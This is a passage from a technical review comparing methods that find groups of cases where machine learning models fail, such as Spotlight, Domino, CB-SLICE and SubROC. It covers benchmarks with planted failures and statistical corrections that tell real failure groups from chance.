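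Without a minimum total weight, the ball would shrink around the single worst case. D'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To avoid settling too early on a small region, Spotlight starts with a ball that covers everything and lowers the minimum gradually. With 10,000 cases, a minimum of 2% means a total weight of 200, the same as the size of Q. But most cases in the ball have a weight below 1, so the ball has to include more than 200 cases and can't isolate Q exactly.

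To find more regions, Spotlight lowers the loss of the cases it has already covered and searches again. It sets the loss of the case with the highest weight to zero and halves the loss of a case with half that weight.

On a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor lighting, and Asian people. The images in each of GEORGE's clusters on the same data had the same label but little else in common. On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model almost always classified as negative because it had been trained only on English sentences. The individual reviews with the highest loss were nearly all mislabelled, with star ratings that contradicted the text. Searching for a whole region rather than individual examples helps to avoid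 such isolated mistakes in the data.

Spotlight can find a problem that affects several classes, which GEORGE can't do because it only divides up existing classes. But Spotlight uses only the loss, so unlike Domino, it can't distinguish false alarms from missed cases.

### A scale from blind to error-driven

Two more recent methods rely on the error even more openly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, introduce MCSD, which links each case to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights that maximise

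sum of w × loss + λ × (sum of w × w′ over all linked pairs)

where w and w′ are the weights of the two cases in a pair, and the total weight can't exceed a set share of the data. At λ = 0, MCSD simply picks the cases with the highest loss. At a very large λ, it picks the most tightly connected cases, whatever their loss.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) clusters only the cases that the model got wrong. It works on models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and base the final answer on them. It groups the errors by these concept predictions. In a test on bird photographs, it linked one slice of misclassified land birds to medium-sized birds and lake backgrounds. But the model classified about 80% of all land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not predict its errors well.

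The table orders the methods by how much the error influences the groups.

| Method | Basis of the groups | Role of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-means on an outside embedding | Similarity | Ranks the finished clusters |
| GEORGE with UMAP | Similarity in the model's own features, within each class | Affects the groups only through the model's features |
| PlaneSpot | A two-dimensional map and the model's confidence | Adds one weighted coordinate |
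| Domino | Embedding, true label and prediction | Has a weight that the auditor sets |
| Spotlight and MCSD | High loss among similar cases | Directs the search |
| GEORGE with the loss component | Distance from the decision boundary, within each class | Determines the groups almost alone |
| CB-SLICE | Concept predictions | Decides which cases take part |

Bissoto and colleagues' chest X-ray clustering falls between k-means and PlaneSpot because it uses the model's predictions, but those predictions alone don't show whether the model was wrong.

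GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot appeared between 2020 and 2022. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for failures in object detection and image segmentation, describes clustering embeddings as an early approach, but researchers still use these four methods as baselines. Konforti and colleagues compare CB-SLICE with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight, k-means and the newer HiBug2, while Yu and colleagues use Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot. Muse and colleagues use two general clustering methods, Gaussian mixtures and HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions.

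### Failures that cut across the clusters

The main objection to blind clustering is that the failures may be unrelated to the differences between the clusters. Suppose a model reads 4,000 chest X-rays, and clustering their embeddings produces four clusters of 1,000: men standing, men lying down, women standing and women lying down. In each cluster, 100 images have a small text label at the edge. The model gets 60% of the labelled images wrong and 5% of the others.

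Every cluster then contains 60 + 45 = 105 errors, so all four tie at an error rate of 10.5%. An attribute search with a column for text labels would immediately find the 400 labelled images, which have an error rate of 60%. Using more clusters may not help. If the auditor divides the images into 40 clusters of 100, each with 10 labelled images, the expected error rate is still 10.5% in every cluster. But the worst cluster would probably have about 16 errors by chance, and the auditor might waste time looking for an explanation.

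Supporters of clustering can cite Sohoni and colleagues' argument that the model's features must differ between labelled and unlabelled images of the same class, or the model would do equally well on both. This is correct, but the difference may affect only one of the hundreds of directions in the features. Clustering tends to follow the largest differences, which here are sex and posture, and reducing the features to two dimensions may remove the smaller difference altogether. The patches on the skin lesions were easy to find because they changed the features a lot.

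Using the error makes such a failure easier to find. Labels appear on only 10% of all images but on 57% of the errors (240 of 420). At a high γ, Domino would separate the errors from the correct predictions. Even if it then split the errors by sex and posture, a person looking at any of these slices would probably notice the labels. Spotlight has more difficulty because its ball is equally wide in every direction, so it can't cover the labelled images in all four clusters without including many unlabelled ones. It could find them one cluster at a time, but only if a label changes an image's position more than ordinary differences between patients do.

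d'Eon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real set of about 6,000 chest X-rays, where one spotlight picked out images with the letter R at the side. They weren't convinced that Spotlight had helped much, because the pattern was also fairly easy to see among the images with the highest individual losses.

D'Eon and colleagues also compared Spotlight with Gaussian mixtures of 20 or 50 clusters on four datasets. On three, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, the Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher loss but contained fewer cases. They conclude that ordinary clustering tends to split regions of high loss or find smaller failures. The comparison favours Spotlight because it searched for high loss directly, so the results don't show how much of the difference would remain on new cases.

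Muse and colleagues found something similar in a system that repairs software. They wanted groups of similar tasks in which the system either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. Their method produced much more consistent groups than Gaussian mixtures or HDBSCAN did. Some advantage was expected, since the method optimises this consistency directly. But its groups were also at least as coherent as the clusters from the other two methods, which suggests that an auditor can use the error to form groups without giving up similarity.

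## Which methods recover failures planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so researchers plant some and check which methods find them. In most of these tests, methods that grouped examples by both the model's error and their similarity found more of the planted failures than methods that ignored the error. But some methods that relied on the error did as badly as plain clustering. There seems to be no fair comparison of attribute searches with embedding methods.

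### Planting a failure and scoring the search

In a test called SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a computer-drawn picture contains a square. To plant a failure, they chose a group of pictures defined by five to seven features, such as the colour of the square or the presence of text, and mislabelled every training picture in it. The trained network was right about 99% of the time outside the planted groups and almost never right inside them.

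Milder ways of planting failures often didn't work. Mislabelling only half of each group's pictures produced the intended failures in 36 of 50 trials, and mislabelling 30% produced them in 5. Leaving a group out of the training data never worked, because the network still classified that group's pictures correctly.

Researchers can score a search in several ways. Suppose a planted group has 200 cases, and a method returns a slice of 1,000 cases that includes 150 of them. The slice's precision is 15% and its recall is 75%. Dividing the 150 cases in both the slice and the planted group by the 1,050 cases in at least one of them gives an overlap of 14%.

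Precision at ten is the share of cases from the planted group among the ten that the method rates as most typical of the slice. If nine of the ten belong to the group, the score is 0.9, even when 85% of the whole slice consists of other cases. A person looking at the top examples of a high-scoring slice would therefore probably see the planted failure, but the slice as a whole may not show who is affected. Most tests also compare each planted group with whichever slice matches it best, so a method that returns more slices has more chances to score well.

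Plumb and colleagues use a stricter rule for SpotCheck. They count a planted group as found only if at least 80% of it falls within slices that each contain at least 80% planted cases.

### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 2022 on 1,235 settings, each combining a dataset, a trained model and one or more failing groups. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In 706 of the settings, the training data contained a misleading correlation. In another 327, some of the group's training labels were wrong, and in the remaining 202, the group was rare. Domino accurately identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

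Part of this improvement came from Domino's embedding. To test the grouping step alone, the researchers gave every method the same embedding. On photographs with rare or mislabelled groups, Domino's average precision at ten was 0.64, about twice GEORGE's 0.31. In this test, GEORGE clustered an outside embedding within each class, so the deployed model's errors did not affect its groups. This suggests that using the errors helped Domino, although the two methods also differ in other ways, including how they reduce the number of dimensions. Spotlight did worse than GEORGE.

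On photographs with misleading correlations, a much simpler method that sorts cases into the cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino. This makes sense because, in the chest-drain example, most of the missed lung collapses will be in patients without drains. An auditor who suspects a misleading clue can therefore start with the false alarms and missed cases.

### Turning the error off

PlaneSpot allows a more direct test because an auditor can set its weight on the model's confidence to zero and change nothing else. Plumb and colleagues tried four weights on 20 SpotCheck models. On average, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted groups at a weight of 0, 95% at 0.025, 88% at 0.05 and 87% at 0.1. At the best weight, the confidence coordinate covered only a fortieth of the range of the other two coordinates, which run from 0 to 1.

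The size of this gain probably depends on how the failures were planted. The model was wrong about nearly every picture in a planted group and right about nearly every other picture, so low confidence was an almost perfect marker of the group. It would be a much weaker marker of a group in which the model is wrong 40% of the time. However, the 57% may overstate how well blind clustering works. PlaneSpot uses the deployed model's own features, and training on wrong labels strongly pushes the model to represent the planted group differently. An embedding from another model might not separate the group at all.

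Domino can also find fewer groups when it puts too much weight on the error. On the same 20 models, it found 48% of the groups at γ = 5, 72% at γ = 10, 70% at γ = 15 and 60% at γ = 20. An auditor of a real model can't tune γ this way, because the failures are unknown.

The main SpotCheck comparison used 100 other models. PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted groups, Spotlight 79%, Domino 64% and Barlow 43%. Barlow fits a decision tree that separates errors from correct predictions, but the tree splits on image features from another network instead of readable attributes, so its low score is not evidence against attribute searches. All four methods use the model's error, so the large differences in their scores must have other causes.

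Every method found a smaller share of the groups when a model had more planted failures. Many misses happened because a method merged two planted groups into one slice. Using the error may contribute to this, since confidence is low in both groups and doesn't distinguish them.

The methods did much worse on real photographs, even though the researchers lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. They trained models to recognise things such as animals and planted failures on groups such as zebras or elephants with people. In the 65 models that learned all the intended failures, PlaneSpot found 48% of the groups, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%. Spotlight had beaten Domino on the drawn pictures, but Domino found more here, partly because its CLIP embedding suits photographs better.

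### MCSD: high loss among close neighbours

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark. MCSD looks for groups of cases with both high loss and high compactness, which is the average number of neighbour links per member within the group. To compare it fairly with methods that can be applied to new data, they also trained a small network to recognise the kind of case MCSD selected.

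The table shows precision at ten, as a percentage, for each kind of planted failure.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the test. PlaneSpot came last in Yu and colleagues' tests but first in its own developers' earlier ones. One difference is that Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings in their main experiments, whereas PlaneSpot normally uses the deployed model's features.

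All four methods use the error, so the table can't show whether using it helps. It does suggest that high loss is more useful when the method also directly requires the cases to be close together. An experiment on photographs of blond people supports this. The deployed model, which had to recognise blond hair, classified 76.4% of them correctly overall. With no weight on compactness, MCSD chose the photographs with the highest loss, and the small network then selected test photographs on which the model was right 27.8% of the time. At a weight of 0.8, this figure fell to 18.1%. Requiring compactness thus helped find more errors in new data, probably because scattered errors have little in common that a network can learn. At a weight of 3, the figure rose to 45.1%, as similarity began to outweigh the error.

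At the weight the researchers chose, the slice consisted largely of blond men, a known weak point of such models. Training on more photographs of blond men and of a second slice, found among people who weren't blond, raised accuracy in the worst group from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random photographs raised it only to 42.4%.

The study also found that the deployed model did better than average on some of the benchmark's supposedly failing groups, so a method would have been right to ignore them. Yu and colleagues therefore used only the worst-performing group in each setting.

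### CB-SLICE: clustering only the errors

CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., ICML 2026) clusters only the errors of models that predict readable concepts before making a final prediction. For each concept, it calculates how much the final prediction is expected to change if that concept is fixed as present or absent. It keeps the ten most influential concepts per class and clusters the errors by the model's predictions of those concepts. The clustering also favours groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones, so that each slice reflects one kind of mistake.

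The researchers used four datasets with known failing groups. The bird images show land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The bird usually matches the background, and the failing groups are the mismatches. In the pet images, the failing groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In the digit task, the model adds two digits. It fails on pairs of twos, which are rare in training, and on pairs of ones that are not red, because most pairs of ones in training are red. The face images have known failing groups, such as blond men, that were not planted. The table gives precision at ten for models that learned the concepts before the final task.

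| Method | Birds | Faces | Pets | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| k-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

K-means, which doesn't use the model's errors, does badly on every dataset, and Spotlight does no better even though it relies on them. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. GEORGE matches CB-SLICE on the pet dataset but falls far behind on the others. Outdoor cats are probably easy for it to find because they make up 17% of the cats and their backgrounds look different. Land birds on water, by comparison, make up only 5% of the land birds.

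K-means was at a disadvantage in one respect because it had only four clusters, while CB-SLICE had ten slices. The researchers chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score and the number of slices by a different rule. With 3,696 bird images, the four clusters averaged 924 images each. A cluster of that size would be only 17% planted cases even if it contained all 155 land birds on water.

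CB-SLICE also gains a large advantage by discarding the correct predictions. The model's accuracy in each group implies that it misclassified about 115 of the bird images. The two planted groups account for only 5% of the images but about 44% of these errors. Just separating the misclassified land birds from the misclassified water birds would produce one list with about 91% planted cases and another with about 27%, an average of 59%. The same average is 70% for CB-SLICE's slices, 17% for Domino's and 3% for k-means's. Most of CB-SLICE's lead over k-means on this measure could therefore come from looking only at errors, and a smaller part from the concepts.

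Planted failures are also an incomplete list of a model's failures. In the digit task, CB-SLICE found a slice in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. This failure is real, but it doesn't count toward the method's score because nobody planted it.

### A reversed ranking in the Adult data

Siegl and colleagues tested SubROC on tabular data rather than images, using the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income. They randomly chose a subgroup defined by up to three conditions. It contained 54 people, about 0.5% of the data they searched. They multiplied these people's predicted scores by −1, which reversed their ranking and reduced the subgroup's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10.

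When SubROC searched by AUC with weights for size and class balance, its top results at all three weightings tested included two descriptions that covered almost the same people as the planted subgroup. Without the weights, the search missed the subgroup, probably because smaller subgroups can reach an AUC of 0 by chance.

Searches using two other performance measures also missed the planted subgroup, and none of their top ten results had an overlap with it of even 0.1. One of the measures was SCaPE's ranking loss, which can't exceed the number of negative cases in a subgroup. The published figures imply that only about 11 of the 54 people were negative cases, and the subgroup's ranking loss was 9.93 after the reversal. In the basic search of the same dataset, the top five subgroups had ranking losses that averaged 148 above the overall figure, so a group of 54 could not have made the list.

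The other measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of the cases above each threshold are true positives. This area was still 0.62 after the reversal because most of the subgroup's members were positive. In a group with few positives, it can fall close to 0. All of these searches used error as a guide, but only one way of measuring it revealed the failure. The test used a single planted subgroup in one dataset, so it can't show how often this happens.

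### Attribute searches against embeddings

SubROC's test favours attribute searches because the planted subgroup was defined by conditions the search could combine. Clustering the same people by similarity would probably have missed it, since at most three attributes distinguished the subgroup and the reversal changed none of them.

The image tests, by contrast, favour embeddings. Plumb and colleagues used yes-or-no features to define the failures they planted in SpotCheck, but gave the methods only the pictures. Given a table of the eight features, an exhaustive search could easily check all 6,560 possible conjunctions. It would probably find every group defined by those features, if it allowed rules with up to seven conditions. But that test wouldn't be fair either, because auditors of real models don't get a table of exactly the features that define the failures.

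The HiBug2 results in Konforti and colleagues' study are the closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. They ran HiBug2 as an attribute search, using the true concept labels and checking every combination of up to three conditions. HiBug2 clearly beat k-means on all four datasets, but it beat GEORGE only on the faces and digits, and Domino only on the digits.

However, they searched all the images together instead of one class at a time, because the slices for single classes were too small to score. The concepts don't include the bird's class, so no rule could directly select land birds on water. The closest simple rule, "water background", covers 930 images, of which only 17% are land birds. The low score on birds may therefore be due more to the rules available to the search than to a weakness of attribute searches.

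Chung and colleagues also compared k-means with attribute searches on the same data, but they measured the loss in each group, not whether the methods found a known failure. No published test appears to compare a full attribute search fairly with a well-tuned embedding method on the same planted failures.

Such a test would need cases with both images and a detailed table, such as chest X-rays that radiologists had labelled for drains, text marks and posture. Researchers could simulate the deployed model's predictions, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did in part of their benchmark, so that the planted groups would be the only real failures. They would define some groups by conditions in the table and others by a property visible in the images but missing from the table. The groups' error rates would range from slightly above average to 100%, because mislabelling alone produces only extreme error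 rates.

The researchers would run each embedding method with and without the error, and compare the attribute search with clustering of the same table. Groups learned from the real outcome would also be worth including, because they usually located planted errors best in the tests by Modenesi and colleagues. Every method would return the same number of groups, with settings tuned on separate planted failures, and the researchers would measure precision, recall and error rates on new cases.

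They would then remove columns from the table one at a time. If using the error matters most, searching without it should reduce recovery of the planted groups more than switching between the table and the images does, even for groups with error rates of 20% or 30%. If the kind of data matters most, the attribute search should recover more groups than the other methods until the column that defines the group is removed, and fewer after that.

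## Telling real failure groups from chance

The failures in those tests were certainly real, because researchers had planted them. In an ordinary audit, a group may have a high error rate only because of which cases happened to be in the data. A search for high error picks out these chance groups along with the real failures, which is the best statistical argument for forming groups without using the errors.

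### The worst of 10,000 identical groups

Suppose a model is wrong on a random 10% of cases, so no group is really worse than any other. An auditor compares 10,000 separate groups of 50 cases each. The chance that a group contains exactly k errors comes from the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [50! / (k! × (50 − k)!)] × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50 − k)

A group has 5 errors on average. Adding up P(14), P(15) and so on gives a chance of 0.000285, about 1 in 3,500, that it has 14 or more. But among 10,000 groups, about three will reach this number, and the chance that at least one does is

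1 − (1 − 0.000285)^10,000 ≈ 94%

The same calculation gives a 52% chance for 15 or more errors and 16% for 16 or more. The worst group will therefore most likely have 14 or 15 errors, an error rate of 28% or 30%. It looks about three times as bad as the average, but the model would make only about five errors on 50 new cases of the same kind.

In real searches the candidate groups overlap, so their error rates rise and fall together and the worst is less extreme than this. But many searches compare far more than 10,000 candidates, which makes the worst more extreme. Error rates in larger groups vary less by chance. If each group had 500 cases, the worst of the 10,000 would have an error rate of only about 15%. This is one reason quality functions that favour large groups produce fewer false findings.

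### What the auditor has to correct for

Now suppose the auditor divides 10,000 cases into 25 clusters of 400 by image similarity, without using the errors. If the model is equally accurate everywhere, each cluster behaves like a group chosen in advance, and the worst of the 25 will have an error rate of about 13%. The auditor can test the clusters on the same data and only has to correct for testing 25 of them.

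The simplest way to account for testing many groups is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, usually 5%, by the number of tests. The table shows its effect on a group of 50 cases when the overall error rate is 10%.

| Groups tested | Errors needed among 50 cases | Chance of detecting a group with a true error rate of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 96% |
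| 25 | 13 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 32% |

A search that uses errors to choose groups belongs in the last row even if it reports only five, because it chose those five using the errors of all 10,000. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) states the same principle for clinical trials, that researchers may search as flexibly as they like but must correct for the search that produced the subgroup.

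An auditor can tell real failure groups from chance by holding out some of the cases. The auditor runs the search on the other cases and fixes the list of reported groups before anyone looks at the holdout data. If the search reports five groups, testing them on the holdout data requires a correction for only five tests, however many groups the search considered.

The auditor can instead correct for the whole search by shuffling the errors among the cases, rerunning the entire search and recording the best score. The auditor repeats this many times and accepts a group from the original search only if its score beats 95% of those best scores. Zhang and Neill did much the same for COMPAS with simulated outcomes. The unfairness tree, which tests every split by shuffling, had a false alarm rate close to 5%. When groups overlap heavily, shuffling gives a lower threshold than Bonferroni because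 it accounts for the overlap.

Blind clustering loses its advantage if the model's errors still influence the clusters or the choice among them. An auditor who tries 10, 25 and 50 clusters and reports whichever version contains the worst group has tested 85 clusters. GEORGE's clusters also need more care, because GEORGE forms them from the model's features and the true class, which together determine whether the model was wrong. Even when the test is valid, the worst cluster's measured error rate is probably too high, so the auditor needs new cases to estimate the true rate.

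### False differences in bias-aware clustering

Holstege and colleagues' tests of the partly bias-steered tool they used in the Netherlands show what can happen without these precautions. They ran it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases in five groups. The average bias was the same in every group in one version of the simulation and rose steadily from group to group in the other.

When the groups did not differ, the tool's clusters still showed substantial differences in bias on the data used to form them, but these disappeared on new data. When the groups really differed, the tool still detected the differences on new data, though slightly less often.

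Even with the data split, the tests raised a false alarm in far more than 5% of the simulations when no Bonferroni correction was used. This is expected because five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The correction kept the rate within 5%, but the tests then missed more of the real differences.

The experiment supports using holdout data, but it doesn't show how much of the false difference came from using the bias measure to guide the clustering. The tool uses that measure only to choose which cluster to split next, then splits the cluster by similarity. Clusters formed without the bias measure would also have shown some false differences if ranked by their bias, but the experiment didn't include any for comparison.

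### Testing the variables that formed the clusters

This fault is easy to confuse with a better-known one in cluster analysis. Biologists often cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that an ordinary test is misleading here because a clustering algorithm divides even a uniform population into groups, and it forms those groups so that they differ in the same variables that the biologists then test.

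If an auditor clusters patients by age and blood pressure, it would be a mistake to report as a finding that the cluster with the highest error rate is "significantly older" than the others. Age helped to form the clusters, so some difference in age was almost guaranteed. Comparing error rates between the clusters avoids this mistake, because the auditor didn't use the model's errors to form them.

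Several remedies exist for the biologists' problem. One adjusts the test for the particular clustering algorithm used. Another randomly splits each measured count into two nearly independent parts, then clusters on one and tests on the other. A third runs the whole analysis on artificial data with no clusters to see what differences appear. Bi and colleagues warn that each remedy depends on assumptions about the data or the algorithm.

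Holstege and colleagues found a related problem when they measured bias by the model's predictions instead of its errors. They simulated outcomes that were unrelated to the inputs and fitted a model to them. The model's predictions and the clusters both still depended on the inputs, so an ordinary test often found "bias" between clusters. Holdout data can't remove this difference, because the model does predict differently for different clusters. They therefore compared the difference with those they got after shuffling the true outcomes. When they measured bias by accuracy, ordinary tests rarely raised this false alarm.

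### SubROC with and without its safeguards

Siegl and colleagues compared the full SubROC method to a basic search for groups where the model's AUC is low. On the Adult income data, the basic search's top five groups had 27 members on average, and none was statistically significant. The full method's top five averaged 6,492 members, and all were significant.

Each dataset was divided at random into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for groups, testing their significance and evaluating the results. For every group found in the search, the test draws 1,000 random subsets from the part reserved for significance testing, each with the same size and class mix as the group. The p-value is the share of these subsets whose AUC is at least as low as the group's. Matching the size and class mix matters because the AUC of a small or unbalanced group varies a lot by chance.

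For example, a basic search of the Adult data found a group of 20 people aged 30 to 33 who had a particular vocational qualification and did not live in a family. The group's AUC was 0 because it had only one member of one income class, and the model ranked that person on the wrong side of the other 19. A random subset with the same mix of income classes can also have an AUC of 0 if its only member of that class happens to be badly ranked.

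SubROC then corrects for the number of groups tested. The usual starting point is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

kth smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks groups from smallest to largest p-value, finds the last one whose p-value meets the threshold for its rank, and keeps that group and all those before it. This aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported groups that are false, averaged over many audits. Bonferroni is stricter because it limits the chance of reporting even one false group. SubROC uses a variant called Benjamini–Yekutieli, which remains valid however the groups overlap. For 100 groups, this variant lowers each threshold to about a fifth of its Benjamini–Hochberg value.

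One flaw in the test is that a group with a lower AUC than all 1,000 random subsets gets a p-value of 0, which passes any correction. A group with no real problem has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, so with 100 such groups, the chance that at least one passes could be nearly 10%. Drawing more subsets would reduce that chance.

The full method discards groups that fail the test before it picks the top five, so it is unsurprising that all five passed. The number of original candidates that passed is more informative. The table gives these numbers for the AUC, with and without the weights for size and class balance and the adjustment for redundant groups.

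| Dataset | Cases | Passed in the basic search | Passed in the full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census | 199,523 | 11 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 0 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
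| Credit approval | 690 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 41 |

The same test applied to both columns, so the improvement came from how the search ranked its candidates. The test alone would not have produced large groups. In the basic search of Adult, 14 groups passed it, and the top five had only 25 members on average.

The full method returned no groups on the four smallest datasets. This was probably right for the mushroom data, where the model made almost no errors. On the German credit data, however, the basic search found groups of about 23 people whose AUC was 0.74 below the overall figure, and 250 cases for the search and 250 for the test were too few to tell whether any of these groups was real. An empty result on a dataset of this size is not evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

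### Shuffled attributes as decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies similar safeguards to language models. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. JANUS also creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions, so any difference in error rates between a decoy's "yes" and "no" questions is due to chance.

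Suppose 4 of 41 real properties show a difference above some threshold, and so do 2 of 100 decoys. Chance alone would put about 41 × 0.02 = 0.82 real properties above the threshold, so about 20% of the four findings are probably false. JANUS looks for a threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. It then checks the properties above that threshold on holdout questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

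In a test built to contain a known difficulty, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. Its error rate on questions that required a long chain of lookups was 67 percentage points higher in the search half and 48 points higher in the holdout half. On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine returned groups with high error rates, while JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested. SliceLine's groups may still be real, because JANUS would have missed most moderate differences in samples of 150 and 115 questions.

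Repantis and colleagues also measured false alarms by shuffling the errors 50,000 times. In the benchmark with 41 properties, JANUS selected at least one false pattern in 23% of the repeats, and the holdout check reduced this to 8.5%. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction, did better, with 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's final rate to 3.7%, which was still higher than Benjamini–Hochberg's.

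### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor can also avoid splitting the data by calculating a margin of error wide enough for any group the search might choose. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the same size from the existing cases, with replacement. For each new dataset, they calculate how far each group's average loss moves relative to the overall average, adjust the change for the group's size, and record the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest changes sets the margin for every group.

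Because the margin covers the group whose estimate moved most, the bounds hold for all groups at once, with a probability that approaches 95% as the data grow. The auditor can therefore choose the worst-looking group after seeing the results. The auditor has to fix the collection of possible groups in advance, but it may be infinite, such as every range of ages. It can't include every possible set of cases, since one of those sets is the model's errors.

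In one simulation, a model gave a range for each outcome, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 cases, each with an input between 0 and 5, to check 1,275 intervals of that input. They found with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

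Shorter intervals have looser bounds because they contain fewer cases. In the recommended version, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary survey, but only for groups above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%. A group half the size of that threshold has a margin four times as wide as a group at the threshold.

Cherian and Candès consider a limit on the false discovery rate strict enough for raising an alarm, as opposed to certifying that a model is safe. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to look for groups in the COMPAS data whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, with the false discovery rate held at 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. It provably controls the false discovery rate in large samples when the groups don't overlap or when the loss is 0 or 1. *Empirical Likelihood-Based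 Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same correction to a different test.

Requiring a minimum difference also prevents trivial findings, because in a large enough dataset even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a group's disadvantage exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Suppose somebody named groups P and Q from the earlier table before looking at the errors. P's error rate is 6 points above the overall rate, which is far too much to be chance in 2,000 cases. But the lower 95% bound on that gap, by the usual normal approximation, is 4.7 points, so the auditor can't certify that P exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. Q's lower bound is 24 points, well above the tolerance.

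### The cost to small groups

All these safeguards make small groups harder to find. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that splitting the data requires no assumptions but may reduce the power to discover anything. Repeating the split many times and combining the results doesn't fully solve this, because each split can produce different groups, making it unclear which group the combined result describes.

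In the example of 10,000 groups, suppose one of the groups of 50 has a true error rate of 30% and all the others have 10%. An auditor who uses all the data and corrects for 10,000 tests detects the group 32% of the time. Splitting the data in half lowers this to about 18%. Each half then contains only 25 members of the group, which ranks among the ten worst in the search half about 37% of the time. To pass a correction for ten tests, the group also needs at least 8 errors in the holdout half, which happens 49% of the time. If the group had 200 members, either approach would almost always find it.

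Splitting still has advantages. It works even when nobody can list the candidate groups, and it gives a fair estimate of the error rate. In the unsplit analysis, a group of 50 passes only if it has at least 17 errors, so the estimated rate for a passing group is always at least 34%, even though the true rate is 30%.

Bi and colleagues point out that when the data are split for clustering, a rare group may be missing from one part, and the auditor needs a rule for assigning holdout cases to clusters learned from the other part. Holstege and colleagues assign each new case to the cluster with the nearest centre.

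The published tests show similar losses of statistical power. When Repantis and colleagues simulated a property that raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of runs in all three set-ups. JANUS reached 80% of runs only when the increase was about 36 points in the two easier set-ups and 46 points in the hardest. In a simulation by Cherian and Candès, the task was to certify intervals in which the model's error was acceptably low. Their recommended bounds certified 15% of the qualifying intervals with 100 cases and 74% with 1,600. In the smaller samples, the bounds held in only 81% to 85% of trials instead of the intended 90%.

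How much statistical power an auditor should give up depends on how the finding will be used. Tang and colleagues distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, and early screening, where missing a real problem may be worse than a false alarm. For screening, they offer tests that detect more real violations but allow more false alarms near the tolerance limit.

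A developer can check a doubtful finding by collecting new cases from the suspected group alone. If the group's true error rate is 30%, a hundred new cases would almost always be enough to confirm the problem. The developer would not need to correct for the original search, because they would be testing only one group.

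## Failures that follow no recorded attribute

An attribute search can't find a group that no recorded attribute describes, as the chest-drain case showed. Supporters of clustering see this as the main reason to prefer it. The chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues tests that claim on real patients by comparing clusters with groups based on recorded attributes. The deployed model's performance varied much more between clusters than between attribute groups, but much of the extra variation arose because the model's own predictions helped to form the clusters.

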